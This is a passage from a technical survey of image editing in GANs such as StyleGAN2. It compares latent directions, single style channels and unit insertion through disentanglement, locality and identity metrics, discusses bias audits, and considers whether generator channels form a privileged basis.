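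In a visual comparison, edits in W+ often changed the background, even when the prompt was only "angry", while edits in S preserved it much better. The S edits used StyleCLIP's global directions, which can change many channels at once, and the W+ edits used StyleCLIP's trained networks. The comparison therefore varies both the space and the method of finding edits, and it doesn't test single channels.

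The 3D results come from a different group and use only 10,000 images per generator. They also show an intermediate space scoring better than Z, but they include no comparison between W and style channels. A high DCI score does not necessarily mean easy editing. Shifting a sine's phase by a full turn changes nothing, so moving steadily in one direction can first strengthen an effect and then reverse it. InterFaceGAN's edits preserved a face's identity in only 30% of cases in π-GAN, whose frequencies and phases score 0.80 and 0.91, compared with 71% in EG3D, where completeness is only 0.51.

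Simsar and colleagues edit a face by copying selected coordinates from a reference face with the desired attribute. A random forest, a model built from many decision trees, ranks the coordinates by how well they predict that attribute, and the method copies as many as it can without exceeding a limit on identity change. It preserved identity in 74% of cases in π-GAN and 73% in EG3D, but its advantage over InterFaceGAN's straight directions almost disappeared in EG3D, the generator that resembles StyleGAN. The limit on identity change also helps the method on this measure, although the final test used a different face-recognition network. SeFa preserved identity in 62% of π-GAN cases, but its hand-picked directions only roughly matched the requested edits, and an edit that changes little will preserve identity.

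### Scoring directions as new axes

Since DCI penalizes W for its choice of axes, a fairer test of latent directions would use the directions as axes. Khrulkov, Mirvakhabova and colleagues (2021) came close to this in *Disentangled Representations from Non-Disentangled Models*. They trained StyleGAN2 on four image datasets with exactly known factors of variation, such as an object's shape or colour. They used each direction-finding method to find ten perpendicular directions in each generator's W, and took the position along each as a coordinate. They then trained a second network to predict these ten coordinates from an image and scored its predictions.

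The main score is the mutual information gap (MIG). For each known factor, it measures how much information each coordinate carries about the factor, subtracts the second-highest value from the highest, and normalizes the difference. A factor shared equally between two coordinates scores 0.

| Method | Cars3D | 3D Shapes | MPI3D | Isaac3D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 0.143 | 0.188 | 0.160 | 0.190 |
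| SeFa | 0.137 | 0.216 | 0.198 | 0.448 |
| Learned search | 0.107 | 0.160 | 0.073 | 0.140 |
| DeepSpectral | 0.098 | 0.398 | 0.155 | 0.352 |

DeepSpectral, Khrulkov and colleagues' own method, resembles SeFa but measures how strongly a direction changes the output of a deeper layer at one fixed latent code. This addresses the objection that SeFa considers only the first affine map.

No method does best on every dataset. The differences on Cars3D are small compared with the variation between training runs, and the Isaac3D results come from a single generator. SeFa does better than GANSpace on the other three datasets, which supports Shen and Zhou's ranking of SeFa above GANSpace over the reverse ranking by Yüksel and colleagues. Learned search does poorly, perhaps because the researchers allowed it only ten directions and it has no way to rank a larger set and keep the best.

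On Isaac3D, SeFa's 0.448 also exceeds the 0.328 and 0.404 of two versions of InfoStyleGAN, a generator trained to separate factors. An ordinary W can therefore contain directions that match known factors about as well as coordinates designed for the purpose. All these scores are far below the maximum of 1, though the second network's errors may account for some of the shortfall. The table has no row for style channels or for W's own coordinates, so it doesn't show whether directions score higher than either.

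### Attribute Dependency

Attribute Dependency (AD) scores edits, unlike MIG and DCI, which score codes without editing anything. Wu and colleagues apply an edit for a target attribute $t$, such as grey hair, and use classifiers to measure how much the other attributes change. They use each classifier's logit, its raw output before conversion to a probability, because probabilities barely distinguish light lipstick from strong lipstick once the classifier is confident.

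Let $d_i$ be the change in the logit for attribute $i$, divided by the standard deviation of that logit over 500,000 generated faces. There are 31 attributes, so 30 remain besides the target. The two versions of the score, averaged over the edited faces, are

$$\text{mean-AD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\tfrac{1}{30} \sum_{i \neq t} d_i\Big], \qquad \text{max-AD} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\max_{i \neq t} d_i\Big]$$

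Lower is better for both mean-AD and max-AD. If an edit changed one other attribute by 0.9 standard deviations and left the remaining 29 unchanged, its mean-AD would be 0.03 but its max-AD would be 0.9.

A stronger edit usually has larger side effects, so a fair comparison must test every method at the same edit strength. Wu and colleagues rank the faces from the strongest presence of the target attribute to the weakest, and take those between 50% and 75% of the way down the list, which show the attribute mildly or not at all. They leave out the last quarter because those faces would be harder to edit realistically. For each face and method, they use a bisection search to find the step that moves the target logit by a chosen amount, from a quarter of a standard deviation to a full one. They allow an error of 5% of a standard deviation and drop a face if the search hasn't succeeded after 20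 attempts. The final scores use the same 3,000 faces for every method.

The comparison also includes a control without any edit, which keeps a face's style code and redraws only the random noise that each layer receives. Any resulting change in the logits comes from the classifiers' sensitivity to irrelevant details, so a method's side effects count only if they exceed this change.

The published formulas for AD contain no absolute-value signs, so it is unclear whether they use signed or absolute changes. Suppose an edit changes three other attributes by 0.1, −0.3 and 0.2 standard deviations. The signed changes have a mean of zero and a maximum of 0.2, while the absolute changes have a mean of 0.2 and a maximum of 0.3. Absolute values are the more plausible reading. Wu and colleagues describe AD as the degree of change in other attributes, and a signed mean would hide some of that change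 by letting opposite side effects cancel. Their noise control also makes more sense with absolute values, since random signed changes would average out to about zero.

### Single channels against GANSpace and InterFaceGAN

Wu and colleagues compared single style channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on gender, grey hair and lipstick. The single channels had the lowest mean-AD for all three attributes at every edit strength, and lower max-AD as well. They also changed the person's identity less, as measured by the distance between embeddings from the face-recognition network FaceNet before and after an edit. The paper plots the results as curves without a table of values, so they show the order of the methods clearly but not the exact margins.

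The example images suggest where the differences come from. At a strength of 1.5 standard deviations, GANSpace's lipstick edit also changes the lightness of the face, and its grey-hair edit makes the face look older. InterFaceGAN's grey-hair edit adds wrinkles, and its lipstick edit sometimes makes the face look like a different person. The single-channel edits appear to change only the target attribute.

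This is the most direct evidence in favour of single channels, because it measures the effects of interventions at equal strength on the same faces. But each of its three attributes already had a single-channel control, which the researchers had picked out by hand. The test leaves out attributes like "young" and "chubby", for which they had found no such channel. It therefore shows that a good single channel, where one exists, causes fewer side effects than these two methods' directions. It doesn't show that single channels are better for attributes in general, or that no direction in W could do as well, since neither GANSpace nor InterFaceGAN searches for the direction with the lowest AD.

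The classifiers could also distort the comparison. Wu and colleagues found that their lipstick classifier tends to recognize lipstick on women but may miss it on men, and that their grey-hair classifier may miss grey hair on women. An edit that makes a face more feminine can therefore raise the lipstick score without adding much lipstick. An edit that changes only the lips has to add more lipstick to reach the same score, so equal logit changes don't guarantee equal visible changes. A gender classifier that relies partly on lipstick would also record a side effect even if only the lips had changed. Both errors would make an edit limited to the target attribute score worse, but the single channels still did best. Wu and colleagues reduced the problem by measuring how much the logit changed instead of whether it crossed zero, but they couldn't eliminate it.

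Some attributes can't be edited with an AD of zero. Turning black hair grey, for example, has to lower the score for black hair, which is one of the 31 attributes. AD is useful for comparing methods on the same target, but using it to compare a grey-hair edit with a lipstick edit would be misleading.

### Measuring where an edit acts

AD doesn't measure where an image changes. A lipstick edit that also changed the wall behind the person could have a very low AD, because none of the classifiers measures the wall's appearance. Locality therefore requires a separate measurement, usually of how much the pixels change inside and outside a target region. Collins and colleagues compared methods this way, holding the change inside the region equal, much as AD fixes the change in the target attribute.

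*PandA* (Oldfield, Tzelepis and colleagues, 2022) compares single style channels with GANSpace and SeFa on faces from the FFHQ domain. The comparison covers edits to four regions, with 10,000 samples per edit, and uses ROIR, a score that is lower when an edit is more local.

| Method | First edit | Second edit | Third edit | Fourth edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GANSpace | 2.80 | 4.89 | 3.25 | 2.44 |
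| SeFa | 5.01 | 6.89 | 3.45 | 5.04 |
| Single style channels | 1.26 | 1.70 | 1.24 | 2.06 |

Style channels were the most local of the three in every case, though only narrowly in the fourth. This agrees with the large number of locally active channels in the face generator. Unlike the AD test, this comparison comes from researchers with no stake in StyleSpace, but they have a stake in their own method, which they report to be even more local.

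PandA splits a feature map into "appearances", which are mixtures of channels, and "parts", which are groups of positions. An edit adds an appearance only at the chosen part, so it can recolour one eye without changing the other. The edit can use many channels and still be local because, as in GAN Dissection, its positions are limited. GANSpace and SeFa were not designed to find local edits. Their poor scores show that directions chosen for variance or gain are seldom local, but they don't show that latent directions can't be local.

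Zhu, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Region-Based Semantic Factorization in GANs*, search for local directions explicitly. Their method, ReSeFa, takes one generated image and a rough box around, say, the mouth. It computes two matrices of derivatives, $J_f$ for the pixels inside the box and $J_b$ for the rest, and looks for the direction that changes the inside most relative to the outside:

$$n^* = \arg\max_n \frac{n^T J_f^T J_f\, n}{n^T J_b^T J_b\, n}$$

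Imagine an image with one mouth pixel, which changes by $2n_1 + n_2$, and one background pixel, which changes by $n_1 + n_2$. Changing either coordinate alone affects both pixels. The direction $(1, -1)$ changes the mouth by 1 and the background by 0, so it is perfectly local even though neither coordinate is. In a real generator, the background has far too many pixels for a direction to leave them all exactly unchanged, so the method finds the best compromise. (It also adds a small constant to the denominator in case some direction has no effect on the background.)

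In StyleGAN2, directions found this way from a single face also closed the eyes, changed the size of the nose or added lipstick on other faces. In BigGAN, one direction changed a bird's pose and barely affected the grass or branch around it. Zhu and colleagues report more precise local control than earlier methods, and their comparisons include StyleSpace. Their results are compatible with the ROIR scores, since ReSeFa optimizes for locality and its predecessor, SeFa, does not.

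The derivatives that ReSeFa uses describe only very small edits, as do the gradient maps used to select locally active style channels. *Optimizing Latent Space Directions For GAN-based Local Image Editing* (2021) argues that this is why StyleSpace edits get worse as they become stronger, and presents example images in which its own optimized directions degrade less. The criticism applies more to how channels are selected than to the edits themselves, since researchers can test a selected channel at full strength.

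### Methods without a common test

These studies compare different pairs of methods on different measures. They compare single style channels with GANSpace and InterFaceGAN on AD, but with SeFa only on locality. They compare learned search with GANSpace and SeFa on MIG, but never with style channels. Neither the AD nor the ROIR results include StyleCLIP's multi-channel edits, so they don't show whether adding channels to an edit makes it less disentangled or less local.

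These comparisons do not include GAN Dissection's sets of units. The original experiments used Progressive GAN, which has neither a W space nor style channels, and measured the amount of an object instead of scores for facial attributes. Researchers could compare all three kinds of edit in StyleGAN2 by ablating units, scaling single styles and moving $w$ in the same generator. They would need to match the change in the target across the three and measure side effects by both attribute and region.

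## How reliably edits cause their intended effect

When Wu and colleagues measured attribute dependency (AD), they excluded any face on which an edit couldn't reach the required strength. Their scores therefore measure the side effects of successful edits, but not how often an edit works, on which images, or how strong a user can make it.

An edit, such as moving along a direction that adds wrinkles to a face, can support three claims. The first is that the edit changed the image. This is easy to establish because the generator is a fixed function, so if the per-pixel noise stays the same, any difference between the two images comes from the edit. The second is that the edit added only wrinkles, which requires measuring everything else that might have changed. The third is that the image shows how this person would look with wrinkles. This is a claim about the world that no intervention inside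 the generator can test, and it holds only if the generator has learned the right relations between attributes from its training photographs.

Every edit described so far establishes the first claim for the images tested. The ways edits fail help show how far the other two claims hold.

### Doors in the sky

Bau and colleagues set the same 20 door units to the same fixed values at single positions in layer 4 of their church generator. This often produced a door on buildings, especially where there was already a window or brickwork. The doors on five example buildings differed in size, orientation, material and style, and each matched its building. Inserting the units where there was already a door could enlarge it. The units produced no door in the sky or on trees.

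The 20 units are therefore only part of what causes a door to appear. The other channels and the feature values at neighbouring positions also determine whether the door appears and what it looks like.

To see where the effect was lost, Bau and colleagues measured how much the insertion changed each later layer, relative to the usual size of each channel's values. The change grew from layer to layer and peaked at layer 12. At layer 14, it was larger for insertions near buildings than for insertions near trees or sky. Later layers can thus suppress a change made earlier, but the paper does not explain how.

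An ordinary convolution followed by a nonlinear function would be enough to make the door signal's effect depend on a nearby building signal. Suppose a later channel computes $\max(0,\, d + b - 1.5)$, where $d$ is the strength of the door signal and $b$ is the strength of the building signal nearby. When $d = 1$, the output is 0.5 if $b = 1$ but 0 if $b = 0$, so without the building signal, the door signal goes no further through this channel.

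An average such as the ACE hides this dependence on context. If inserting a door worked at 60% of positions on buildings and nowhere else, and buildings covered 30% of the image, it would work at 18% of random positions. A control that worked 18% of the time on every background would have the same average. Bau and colleagues therefore also reported the effect separately for each kind of background.

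### Attribute combinations that do not appear

GANSpace's wrinkle edit, which moves the code along one principal component at a single layer, ages adults but leaves children's faces almost unchanged. Härkönen and colleagues found that the results of edits for makeup, white hair and baldness also varied from face to face, but their head-rotation edit worked on every head they tried.

They also combined two components, one roughly controlling masculinity and the other age, and varied each by up to three units in either direction from one starting face. The two worked independently except in one corner of the resulting grid, where the generator did not produce a masculine little boy. The other three corners are just as far from the starting face, so distance can't explain the failure.

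Härkönen and colleagues suggest that the generator inherits such gaps from its training set. Photographs of wrinkled children are rare, and a discriminator would probably score such an image as fake, so training does little to push the generator toward producing one. The same kind of correlation that prevents the user from adding wrinkles to a child's face also makes InterFaceGAN's age edit add unwanted eyeglasses.

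Rarity alone doesn't rule out a combination, since InterFaceGAN's pose edit produced profile views even though they were scarce in the training photographs. In the wrinkle result, one direction at one layer didn't produce a wrinkled child. A search aimed at children's faces might find another direction that does, so the result doesn't prove that the generator can't produce one.

### Long moves and loss of identity

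Shen, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *InterFaceGAN*, an extended account of the method, call the loss of identity in long edits the "distance effect".

The formula $z + \alpha n$ partly explains this, because the starting code $z$ stays fixed while the edit $\alpha n$ grows with $\alpha$. Shen and colleagues use $n$ itself as the code for an infinitely long move, so every starting face would end as the same face. A typical code in 512 dimensions has a length of about 22.6. If it starts on the boundary, a move of 5 changes its direction by about 12 degrees, and a move of 22.6 changes it by 45 degrees.

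The code becomes improbable long before it loses most of the starting face. At a distance of 5, random sampling would almost never produce it, so the generator has had almost no training on such codes. Shen and colleagues blame the failure on their assumption that attributes vary linearly with distance, and suggest nonlinear edits instead. Both explanations can be true, because training does nothing in particular to keep the relation linear where there are no samples.

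How far an edit can go before the image becomes unrealistic depends on the direction. In GANSpace, the first ten or so components work well up to about two standard deviations from the mean, and beyond that the images become unrealistic. A later component, which controls the roundness of the face, can work up to 20 standard deviations. Later components have smaller standard deviations, so this is a shorter distance in W than 20 standard deviations along an early component, but random codes would still almost never lie that far out. Leaving the training distribution therefore risks spoiling the image but doesn't always do so.

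Shen and colleagues measured identity loss with a face-recognition network that converts each face into 256 numbers. The table gives the cosine distance between the numbers before and after an edit, so a higher value means a less similar face.

| Edit | Progressive GAN, Z | StyleGAN, Z | StyleGAN, W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pose | 0.48 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Smile | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.21 |
| Age | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
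| Gender | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.40 |
| Eyeglasses | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.37 |

In StyleGAN, edits in W preserved identity better than edits in Z for every attribute except pose. Some of the measured change in identity comes from the recognition network itself. The researchers note that turned heads are hard for such networks to recognize, and that eyeglasses can disguise real people too.

For some attributes, limiting an edit to certain layers reduces the identity change more than the intended effect. An age edit at layers 6 and 7 of StyleGAN kept about a third of the full edit's effect on the age score (0.19 out of 0.54) but only about a fifth of its effect on identity (0.06 out of 0.28). The gender edit gained little from this approach, because at layers 2 and 3 it kept nearly all of its effect on both gender (0.44 out of 0.45) and identity (0.37 out of 0.40).

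### Reconstructing a photograph and editing it

Finding a code that reproduces a real photograph is called inversion. That code may lie outside the usual distribution before any edit begins.

Wu and colleagues inverted photographs by optimization, adjusting a code step by step until the generated image matched the photograph. They did this separately in W, W+ and S. Codes fitted in S reproduced the photographs best, followed by W+ and then W. The order was reversed for editing, where codes fitted in W gave the most natural results and codes fitted in S gave the least natural.

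The reason is that the spaces allow different amounts of freedom. W allows the least. W+ allows far more, but it can't reach every style vector because some of its codes set 1,024 styles with only 512 numbers. S has no such restriction. The extra freedom helps match the photograph's pixels, but it also permits combinations of styles that never occurred in training.

Suppose the styles (4, 0, 3) in the earlier toy network would reproduce a photograph exactly. A search in S can find them, but a search in W can't, because they lie off the plane that ordinary codes can reach. The nearest styles that a search in W could reach are about (3.83, 0.33, 3.17), which reproduce the photograph less exactly but lie where the generator was trained.

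As a compromise, Wu and colleagues trained an encoder, a network that takes a photograph and predicts its style code in one pass. They trained it only to reproduce photographs, which they reduced to 128 by 128 pixels because their computing power was limited. Its reconstructions resembled the photographs but looked somewhat compressed. They then used the encoder's output as the starting point for 50 steps of optimization in S, instead of the usual few thousand. This removed the compression artifacts, and edits to the resulting codes looked natural.

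They believe that the encoder places photographs close to the codes the generator normally uses, and that 50 steps are too few to move them far away. The evidence is a set of example edits, with no success rate. The photographs were new to the encoder but came from FFHQ, the generator's training set, so photographs from elsewhere might be harder.

Shen and colleagues also compared optimization with an encoder, though they used a different generator for each. Optimization took about three minutes per photograph and preserved identity and detail better, while the encoder took less than a tenth of a second.

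The researchers also avoided inversion by training a separate network for each attribute on 10,000 pairs of generated faces, before and after an InterFaceGAN edit. The network learned to turn the first image into the second. It works directly on photographs and preserved identity better than the encoder did. The original edit doesn't have to succeed every time, because the researchers can keep only the pairs whose attribute scores changed most. The network handled eyeglasses and gender well but was weaker on smiles, and they considered it unsuitable for turning heads, which requires larger movements.

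### Explaining a classifier through style channels

A researcher who uses edits as experiments can't discard failed ones as freely as an artist can. For example, researchers can use edits to explain an image classifier. If adding eyeglasses to a face makes the classifier rate it as older, the classifier apparently responds partly to eyeglasses. This conclusion is sound only if the edit changed nothing else.

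Lang and colleagues developed StylEx in *Explaining in Style* (2021) to explain a classifier's decisions. They train a StyleGAN2 together with an encoder, so the method works on photographs. The generator receives $w$ and the classifier's output for the photograph, and training penalizes any difference between the classifier's outputs for the photograph and its reconstruction. Without this penalty, the generator could leave out small details that matter to the classifier.

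AttFind searches for style channels that affect a classifier's score. It raises and lowers each channel in a set of images, measures how the score changes, and selects the channel and direction with the largest average effect. It rejects a channel if moving it either way raises the average score. After each selection, it removes the images that the chosen channel explains and repeats the search on the rest. Lang and colleagues note that the average effect can be seen as an estimate of the average causal effect (ACE).

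To check that the selected channels matter to the classifier, researchers changed up to ten of them in each of 1,000 images and counted how often the classifier's decision flipped. They compared the results with those for channels chosen by a version of Wu and colleagues' observational ranking, which identifies styles that differ between classes.

| Classifier | Observational ranking, standard StyleGAN2 | AttFind, standard StyleGAN2 | AttFind, StylEx training |
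|---|---|---|---|
| Apparent gender | 14.3% | 82.7% | 83.2% |
| Apparent age | 16.9% | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Cats or dogs | 1.0% | 15.7% | 25.0% |
| Species of wild cat | 11.8% | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Healthy or sick leaves | 14.6% | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Retinal disease | 0.0% | 0.0% | 100% |

The first two columns both use a standard StyleGAN2 and differ in how the channels were chosen. For faces, channels chosen by intervention flipped about five times as many classifier decisions as channels chosen by observation. This is strong evidence that a channel can be associated with a class without having much influence on the classifier. However, the comparison favours AttFind, which selects channels for almost the same effect that the test measures. Wu and colleagues designed their ranking to find visible attributes, and in their own work they checked the resulting channels by hand.

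The last column shows the value of including the classifier in training. When it was left out, the retinal generator produced only images that the classifier labeled healthy, so no edit could change the label.

Lang and colleagues also tested whether people could recognize what each channel does. Participants saw two animations of one channel's effect, then had to pick out the same channel from two more animations. They were right 92% to 98% of the time, depending on the classifier, compared with 65% to 91% for channels from the observational ranking. In a second test, other participants described the most prominent change in one to four words, and all of them used "glasses" for the age classifier's top channel.

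These tests show that a channel has a consistent and recognizable effect, but they don't rule out side effects. A channel that always added eyeglasses and slightly wrinkled the skin would pass both tests. Participants were asked for the most prominent change, so they would write "glasses", while the classifier might be responding to the wrinkles. Re-scoring the edited faces for other attributes would have tested for side effects more directly.

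A StylEx edit shows what changes the classifier's output, which may reflect a bias in the classifier's training. Lang and colleagues do not claim that the edits also reveal facts about the world, such as real signs of age or disease.

### Testing face analysis for bias

Bias audits need stronger assurance about the side effects of edits. In *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) investigated whether skin colour itself affects the accuracy of gender classifiers. An earlier study tested commercial classifiers on photographs of members of parliament from Africa and Scandinavia and found the highest error rates for dark-skinned women. But skin colour is correlated with hair length in those photographs, and hair length could also affect the classifiers.

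The researchers used StyleGAN2 to generate matched faces that differed in skin colour, hair length and gender. They learned a latent direction for each attribute much as InterFaceGAN does, but used labels from people because a classifier's biases could have affected the directions. They made 1,000 sets of eight faces, with one face for each combination of light or dark skin, short or medium hair, and male or female appearance.

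Balakrishnan and colleagues took several precautions against side effects. They made each direction perpendicular to the normals of all the other attributes, which stopped shorter hair from also making faces look more masculine. They then had five people rate every image for each of seven attributes and for how fake it looked. They used these ratings in place of the intended values, so a face meant to be female counted as male if the annotators saw a man. They removed ambiguous, unrealistic and young faces, which left 5,335 of the 8,000 images. They then used a regression to estimate each attribute's effect on the classifier's errors while holding the other rated attributes constant.

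The researchers tested two classifiers of their own, which also made the most errors on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary photographs. On the generated faces, skin colour had a negligible effect, while gender, hair length, facial hair, makeup and age had significant effects. They conclude that the skin-colour effect found with the earlier method was probably an effect of hair length.

Two side effects remained. Lengthening a man's hair sometimes added a beard, which probably explains why longer hair didn't increase the error rate for men. Annotators had rated facial hair, so the regression could partly correct for this. Turning a dark-skinned man into a woman tended to add earrings, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and nobody had rated earrings. Earrings could help a classifier recognize dark-skinned women as women and so hide a real effect of skin colour. This weakens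 the study's main finding on the point where it differs from the earlier study's.

Balakrishnan and colleagues list three conditions for interpreting the regression coefficients as causal effects: the model must fit the data reasonably well, include every relevant attribute, and leave out attributes affected by the one under study. The model breaks the second condition because it omits earrings. The third is also doubtful because the model includes makeup and beards, which change with gender. The gender coefficient is better understood as the effect of gender with makeup and facial hair held fixed.

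Even an edit that changed only the intended attribute would not establish how the classifiers treat real people. The generator produces mostly white-looking faces unless an edit changes their appearance, and the researchers cannot tell which combinations of attributes it is unable to produce. They also did not test the commercial systems on the generated faces, so the skin colour result applies directly only to their own two classifiers.

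### Failures by type of control

The effects of all these controls depend on context, because each control acts through later layers that also respond to the rest of the image. Door units add a door only where there is a building, and the wrinkle direction adds wrinkles only to adults. The effects of style channels also vary from image to image. In StylEx, the five channels that most affected the age classifier's score for one face were not the five with the largest average effect.

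Latent directions and style channels are prone to excessively strong edits, since a user can increase either without limit. Unit insertion has this problem less because GAN Dissection takes the fixed value from positions where the object normally appears. Its typical failure is putting a normal value in the wrong place. Latent directions and style channels avoid this failure because they don't let the user choose a position, but style channels have a related limit, since scaling a channel does nothing in regions where it is inactive.

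Edits along latent directions are the most likely to change correlated attributes or lose identity, because they usually change nearly every channel. In Wu and colleagues' comparison, editing single style channels changed identity less, although their earring channel was still entangled with gender. Inversion affects every kind of edit to a photograph, and how much it harms the edit depends on the space in which the user fits the code. A code fitted in W still determines all 9088 style channels, so the user can edit one of them without first fitting them all independently.

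## Whether generator channels form a privileged basis

In Wu and colleagues' tests, changing one style channel disturbed other attributes less than moving along a latent direction did. This could mean that StyleGAN2 tends to keep different attributes in different channels. It could also be a result of the search, because the researchers chose the best of thousands of channels. An equally thorough search through random mixtures of channels might have found controls just as good. Separating these explanations requires identifying which axes the architecture treats differently from other directions, then comparing those axes with other directions in the same network.

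### The symmetry of Z

Suppose a generator's first layer computes $Az + b$. Take any rotation matrix $Q$, for which $Q^TQ = I$. Replace the code $z$ by $Qz$ and the weights $A$ by $AQ^T$:

$$(AQ^T)(Qz) + b = Az + b$$

Rotating each latent code $z$ to $Qz$ and replacing the first-layer weights $A$ with $AQ^T$ leaves the input to every later layer unchanged, because $AQ^TQz = Az$. The rotated codes also have the same distribution as the original ones. If $z$ is a standard Gaussian vector, $Qz$ is also Gaussian, with mean zero and covariance $QIQ^T = I$. (The same holds for points spread evenly over a sphere, as in Progressive GAN.) A generator with weights $AQ^T$ therefore produces the same distribution of images as one with weights $A$, and the training objective has the same value for both. For any generator in which the first coordinate of $z$ controls smiling, there is another with the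 same objective value in which a mixture of all 512 coordinates controls it.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) makes the same kind of argument about word embeddings, the vectors that represent words in a language model. The next layer can undo any invertible linear map applied to the embeddings, not only a rotation, so nothing singles out the coordinate axes.

BigGAN's latent space has less rotational symmetry because the generator splits $z$ into chunks and feeds them to different layers. The weights can compensate for a rotation within one chunk, but not for one that mixes chunks. This fits Voynov and Babenko's ratings, in which coordinate axes scored higher than random directions only in BigGAN.

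The result of training also depends on the starting weights and the optimizer, the rule that updates the weights, and these could still favour some axes. Starting weights drawn from a Gaussian have no preferred direction, and ordinary gradient descent preserves this symmetry because rotating the weights rotates their gradient in the same way. The Adam optimizer, which Karras and colleagues used for Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, does not preserve it, because it scales each weight's update separately according to the size of that weight's recent gradients.

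When a network is trained with Adam, the path of training depends on the coordinates in which the programmer wrote the network. Suppose there are two weights and the loss falls fastest along $(3, 1)$. Gradient descent steps in that direction whatever the axes. Adam's first step changes both weights by the same amount, so it goes along $(1, 1)$. If the axes are turned anticlockwise by 45 degrees, the steepest direction has the coordinates 2.83 and −1.41. Adam again changes both coordinates by the same amount, but it increases the first and decreases the second, which is a step along $(1, 0)$ in the original axes.

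de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, suggest Adam as one possible reason why coordinates without any architectural privilege still become slightly special in language models. Adam could have a similar effect on Z, but the size of that effect is unknown, and the ratings of coordinate axes give no sign of a large one.

### Operations that act on one channel at a time

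The symmetry argument fails for feature channels because the generator applies a nonlinear function to each channel separately. In Progressive GAN and StyleGAN, this function is a leaky rectifier, which keeps positive numbers and multiplies negative ones by 0.2. It turns the channel values $(1, -1)$ into $(1, -0.2)$. If we first rotate the vector anticlockwise by 45 degrees, it becomes about $(1.41, 0)$, which the rectifier leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1, -1)$. Adjusting the surrounding weights can't in general undo this change in the output. To produce the same output with rotated channels, the network would need a nonlinear function that mixed channels.

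Styles have the same effect. Suppose two channels have styles of 2 and 1, so the layer multiplies the feature vector by

$$D = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Rotating the features by 45 degrees turns this operation into

$$QDQ^T = \begin{pmatrix} 1.5 & 0.5 \\ 0.5 & 1.5 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad Q = \frac{1}{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix} 1 & -1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

The off-diagonal entries mean that each new channel receives half of the other's value. Styles cannot produce this, since a style only multiplies its own channel. The matrix would stay diagonal if both styles were 2, but styles differ between channels and change from image to image. A rotation would have to keep the matrix diagonal for every combination of styles. Only reordering the channels or flipping their signs does that, and the leaky rectifier rules out the sign flips.

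In StyleGAN2, two operations act on each channel separately. The rectifier produces the channel, and the style scales it for the next convolution. Progressive GAN has the rectifier but no styles. It also rescales the feature vector at each position to a common length, but this step doesn't depend on the choice of axes, because rotating a vector doesn't change its length. The architectural case for a privileged basis is therefore stronger in StyleGAN2 than in the Progressive GAN generators that GAN Dissection examined.

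*On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) asks which transformations of a network's internal values leave its accuracy unchanged, starting with a two-layer linear network. *The Spotlight Resonance Method* (2025) instead tests where the values lie after training. An elementwise function may cause them to cluster along the axes, but they could also cluster away from the axes or show no relation to them. Whether the architecture treats an axis differently is therefore a separate question from whether the trained network uses that axis.

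### W as an intermediate case

Codes in W vary more in some directions than in others, and PCA can detect this. But the directions of greatest variation are usually mixtures of many coordinates, so this unevenness doesn't favour the coordinate axes. Härkönen and colleagues write that W has no intrinsically preferred directions because the distribution of $z$ is the same in every direction. This reasoning holds for Z but not for W, because the mapping network from Z to W is nonlinear.

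The mapping network distinguishes the axes of W to some extent, since it ends with a leaky rectifier on each coordinate that compresses negative values of $w$ but not positive ones. The generator does not distinguish these axes, because it uses $w$ only through affine maps, which can absorb a rotation just as the first layer of Progressive GAN can.

W's coordinates scored better on DCI than Z's, but attributes are also easier to read from W in general, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the axes. Rotating the $w$ codes at random and scoring them again could isolate it without new images. If the scores stayed the same, the rectifier would have made no measurable difference to how well single coordinates match attributes.

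Unlike in W, each coordinate in StyleSpace multiplies one channel, so the StyleSpace axes are privileged for the same reason that the channels are.

### A special axis without a clear meaning

Elhage and colleagues stress that features often do not align with the axes even when the basis is privileged. In their view, it only makes sense to ask whether a single unit is interpretable if the basis is privileged, and even then the unit may not be interpretable.

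A generator's architecture can't explain why some channels correspond to an object or region and others don't if it treats those channels alike. GAN Dissection reports many channels that match no object. In its living-room generator, almost no channels in the first layer match an object, while many in the middle layers do, although all these layers apply the same kind of nonlinear function to each channel. StyleGAN2 scales all the channels of its main convolutions in the same way, yet in the face model fewer than a third of them consistently affect one region.

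A training objective can align factors of variation with axes that the architecture does not favour. Adding the Hessian penalty to Progressive GAN's training objective did this for the axes of Z.

De Varda and colleagues also distinguish an axis that carries an interpretable feature from one that recurs in independently trained networks. A channel might recur in every face generator and still respond to a mixture of features that nobody has a word for. Researchers can test for recurrence without attribute labels by comparing networks, but a user editing a photograph needs a channel with a recognizable effect.

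### Rotating the units of an image classifier

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) compared units with rotated axes in image classifiers rather than generators. Earlier work had claimed that single units were no more interpretable than random combinations of units. If so, a random rotation should change which concepts appear but not how many.

"Network Dissection" (Bau et al., 2017) examined the 256 units in the fifth convolutional layer of an AlexNet classifier trained on Places205, a collection of scene photographs. For each unit, it compared the positions where activity was in the top 0.5% with human-labelled regions for up to 1,197 concepts. A unit counted as a detector if its intersection over union (IoU) with some concept exceeded 0.04. Randomly rotating the 256-dimensional space reduced the number of distinct concepts with at least one detector by 80%. Partial rotations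 caused smaller drops, which grew as the axes turned further.

Rotating the layer's values removed no information. If the classifier computes $g(r)$ from the original values $r$, a second network that computes $g(Q^T r')$ from the rotated values $r' = Qr$ gives identical answers. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) also reports a test of whether a network could learn to use rotated values. The researchers froze the lower layers of an AlexNet that was 50.3% accurate and retrained the upper layers from scratch. Accuracy rose to 51.9% with the original axes and 51.7% with rotated ones. They also repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365 and one on ImageNet, and the number of concepts fell in both.

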